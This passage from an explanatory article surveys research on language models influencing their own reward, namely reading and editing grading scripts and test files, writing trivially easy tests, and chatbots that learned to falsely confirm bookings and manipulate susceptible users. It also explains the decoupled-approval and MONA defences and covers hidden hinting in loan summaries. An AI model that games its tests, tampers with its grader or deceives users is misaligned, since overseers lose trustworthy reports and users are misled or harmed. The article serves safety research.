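This is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to reward, but it comes from a single run. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Its training may have been too short or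 too uniform to produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either.

The study also doesn't show that the model had the goal of changing its grader. The late checkpoint treated the grader's preferences as fixed and followed them. But the researchers found that on some tests, checkpoints from the run searched for grading scripts and read them in up to a third of attempts. By reading a script, the model can learn what the reward function is, just as an agent could learn how the coin had landed by looking at it. Rewriting the script would change the reward function, which is like setting the coin.

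### Models that could change the grader

Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, trained two models on coding problems where the model could alter the files containing the tests. It rewarded any solution that passed and didn't supervise how the model got there. Both models learned to modify the test files, which means ordinary reinforcement learning taught them to influence the reward function within an episode.

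Højmark and colleagues then measured how strongly these models followed the grader's preferences. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so a model that had learned only to alter tests should have scored about the same as before. Instead, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, though only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. At least in gpt-oss-120b, practice at changing its tests seems to have made the model more inclined to follow the grader's preferences in general.

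A model can also choose an easier reward function without editing any files. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

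This is the career example in a realistic setting. Writing the tests corresponds to choosing which parent to ask, and the easy tests correspond to R_B. But the model didn't need to treat the tests as a way to choose its reward function, because training credited them with the reward for the code. The researchers had also told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice.

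### Models that could change the person

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected ratings of the latest version of the chatbot and trained it on them.

The chatbot, a safety-trained version of Llama 3, learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted approval for bad habits, and told users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. In the therapy conversations, it learned harmful behaviour even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It identified those users from hints in their background information and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed nothing unusual. When the researchers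 used another model to filter out bad conversations before training, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

Much of this didn't involve changing the reward function. The therapy users already liked being encouraged, and the chatbot found out which ones did. The false booking message changed what users believed had happened, while their standard for a good answer stayed the same. The clearest case of influence was a set of conversations in which the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later messages more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The path runs

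advice → what the user does → how the user feels → later ratings

The AI that converted Bob to conspiracy theories gained in the same way. This is Williams and colleagues' best example of an AI changing the person, but they admit that this part of their simulation is unrealistic.

### A model that grades itself

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (October 2026), Zhong trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, without a separate grader. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to follow, and training used that number to strengthen or weaken the answer. Because the same weights produced both the answers and the ratings, each update could also change how the model rated its next answers.

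Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and others praised their own answers as complete and worth full marks.

The training rewarded the rating only for being a valid number, so the model got no direct credit for rating itself generously. Its standards could still drift as a side effect of training on its answers. The model could therefore easily influence its reward function without any motive to do so, much as a current-reward agent can walk across a square that changes its goal. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and 2-billion-parameter models are far smaller than leading ones, but the spread of results illustrates how little a self-chosen reward function constrains what a model becomes.

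None of these experiments tests whether a model would sacrifice reward to get an easier reward function, as the agent in the parents gridworld did. A comparable test for a language model would deduct reward for changing its grader, under both the old and the new standard, and check whether the model still changed it.

### Separating an action from its own rating

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed a defence called decoupled approval in 2020. The model takes one action, but the overseer rates a second one, drawn independently from the same policy. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely.

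An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose an overseer would rate honest work 0.6 and tampering 0, but tampering makes the next rating come out as 1, whatever it is about. If the overseer rates the action that the model takes, tampering gets 1 and honest work gets 0.6, so the model learns to tamper. Now suppose the ratings are decoupled and the model tampers a tenth of the time. A tenth of the ratings are then false, but they are spread over both kinds of action:

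- honest work averages 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64
- tampering averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Decoupling removes the causal path from an action to its own rating, so training favours honest work, although tampering still corrupts the ratings of other actions. The method fails if the model can tamper selectively, for instance by making the overseer's system approve only of tampering.

### Cutting the path through later rewards

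Farquhar and colleagues named their defence MONA, for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, the model learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what the action leads to. The model can learn to take steps that are useful in the long term, but only if they look useful to the overseer in advance.

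In the test-writing task, suppose thorough and easy tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the easy tests, which total 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, over the thorough ones, which total 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.9, so the model gains nothing by making its later task easier. In the real experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both methods. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the held-back tests.

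They prove the general point with a causal influence diagram. An ordinary agent can have an instrumental goal to control every later state and reward. When a MONA agent chooses an action, no path leads from later states or rewards to what it is maximising. The cut is

action → later state or grader → later reward

The tests the model writes still determine how its code will be scored, so MONA fails the path test. MONA passes the motive test for later rewards, much like the current-reward agent that ignores future changes.

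The agent can still have a motive to mislead the overseer about the present action. MONA therefore doesn't prevent flattery that works in a single answer, so developers need other methods for that. It also removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model that came to seek reward in some other way might still plan several steps ahead to get it.

The defence depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and MONA prevented this. But when the researchers based the approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from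 each summary, the model hinted at nationality again. It could once more earn reward through the effect of its summaries on later decisions, even though the copy making those decisions was no longer learning.

Myopic training also rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that the Go program AlphaGo played, which experts took for a blunder until the game was over. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still rely on monitoring. They expected MONA to become useful once models could learn to hide bad behaviour from monitors.
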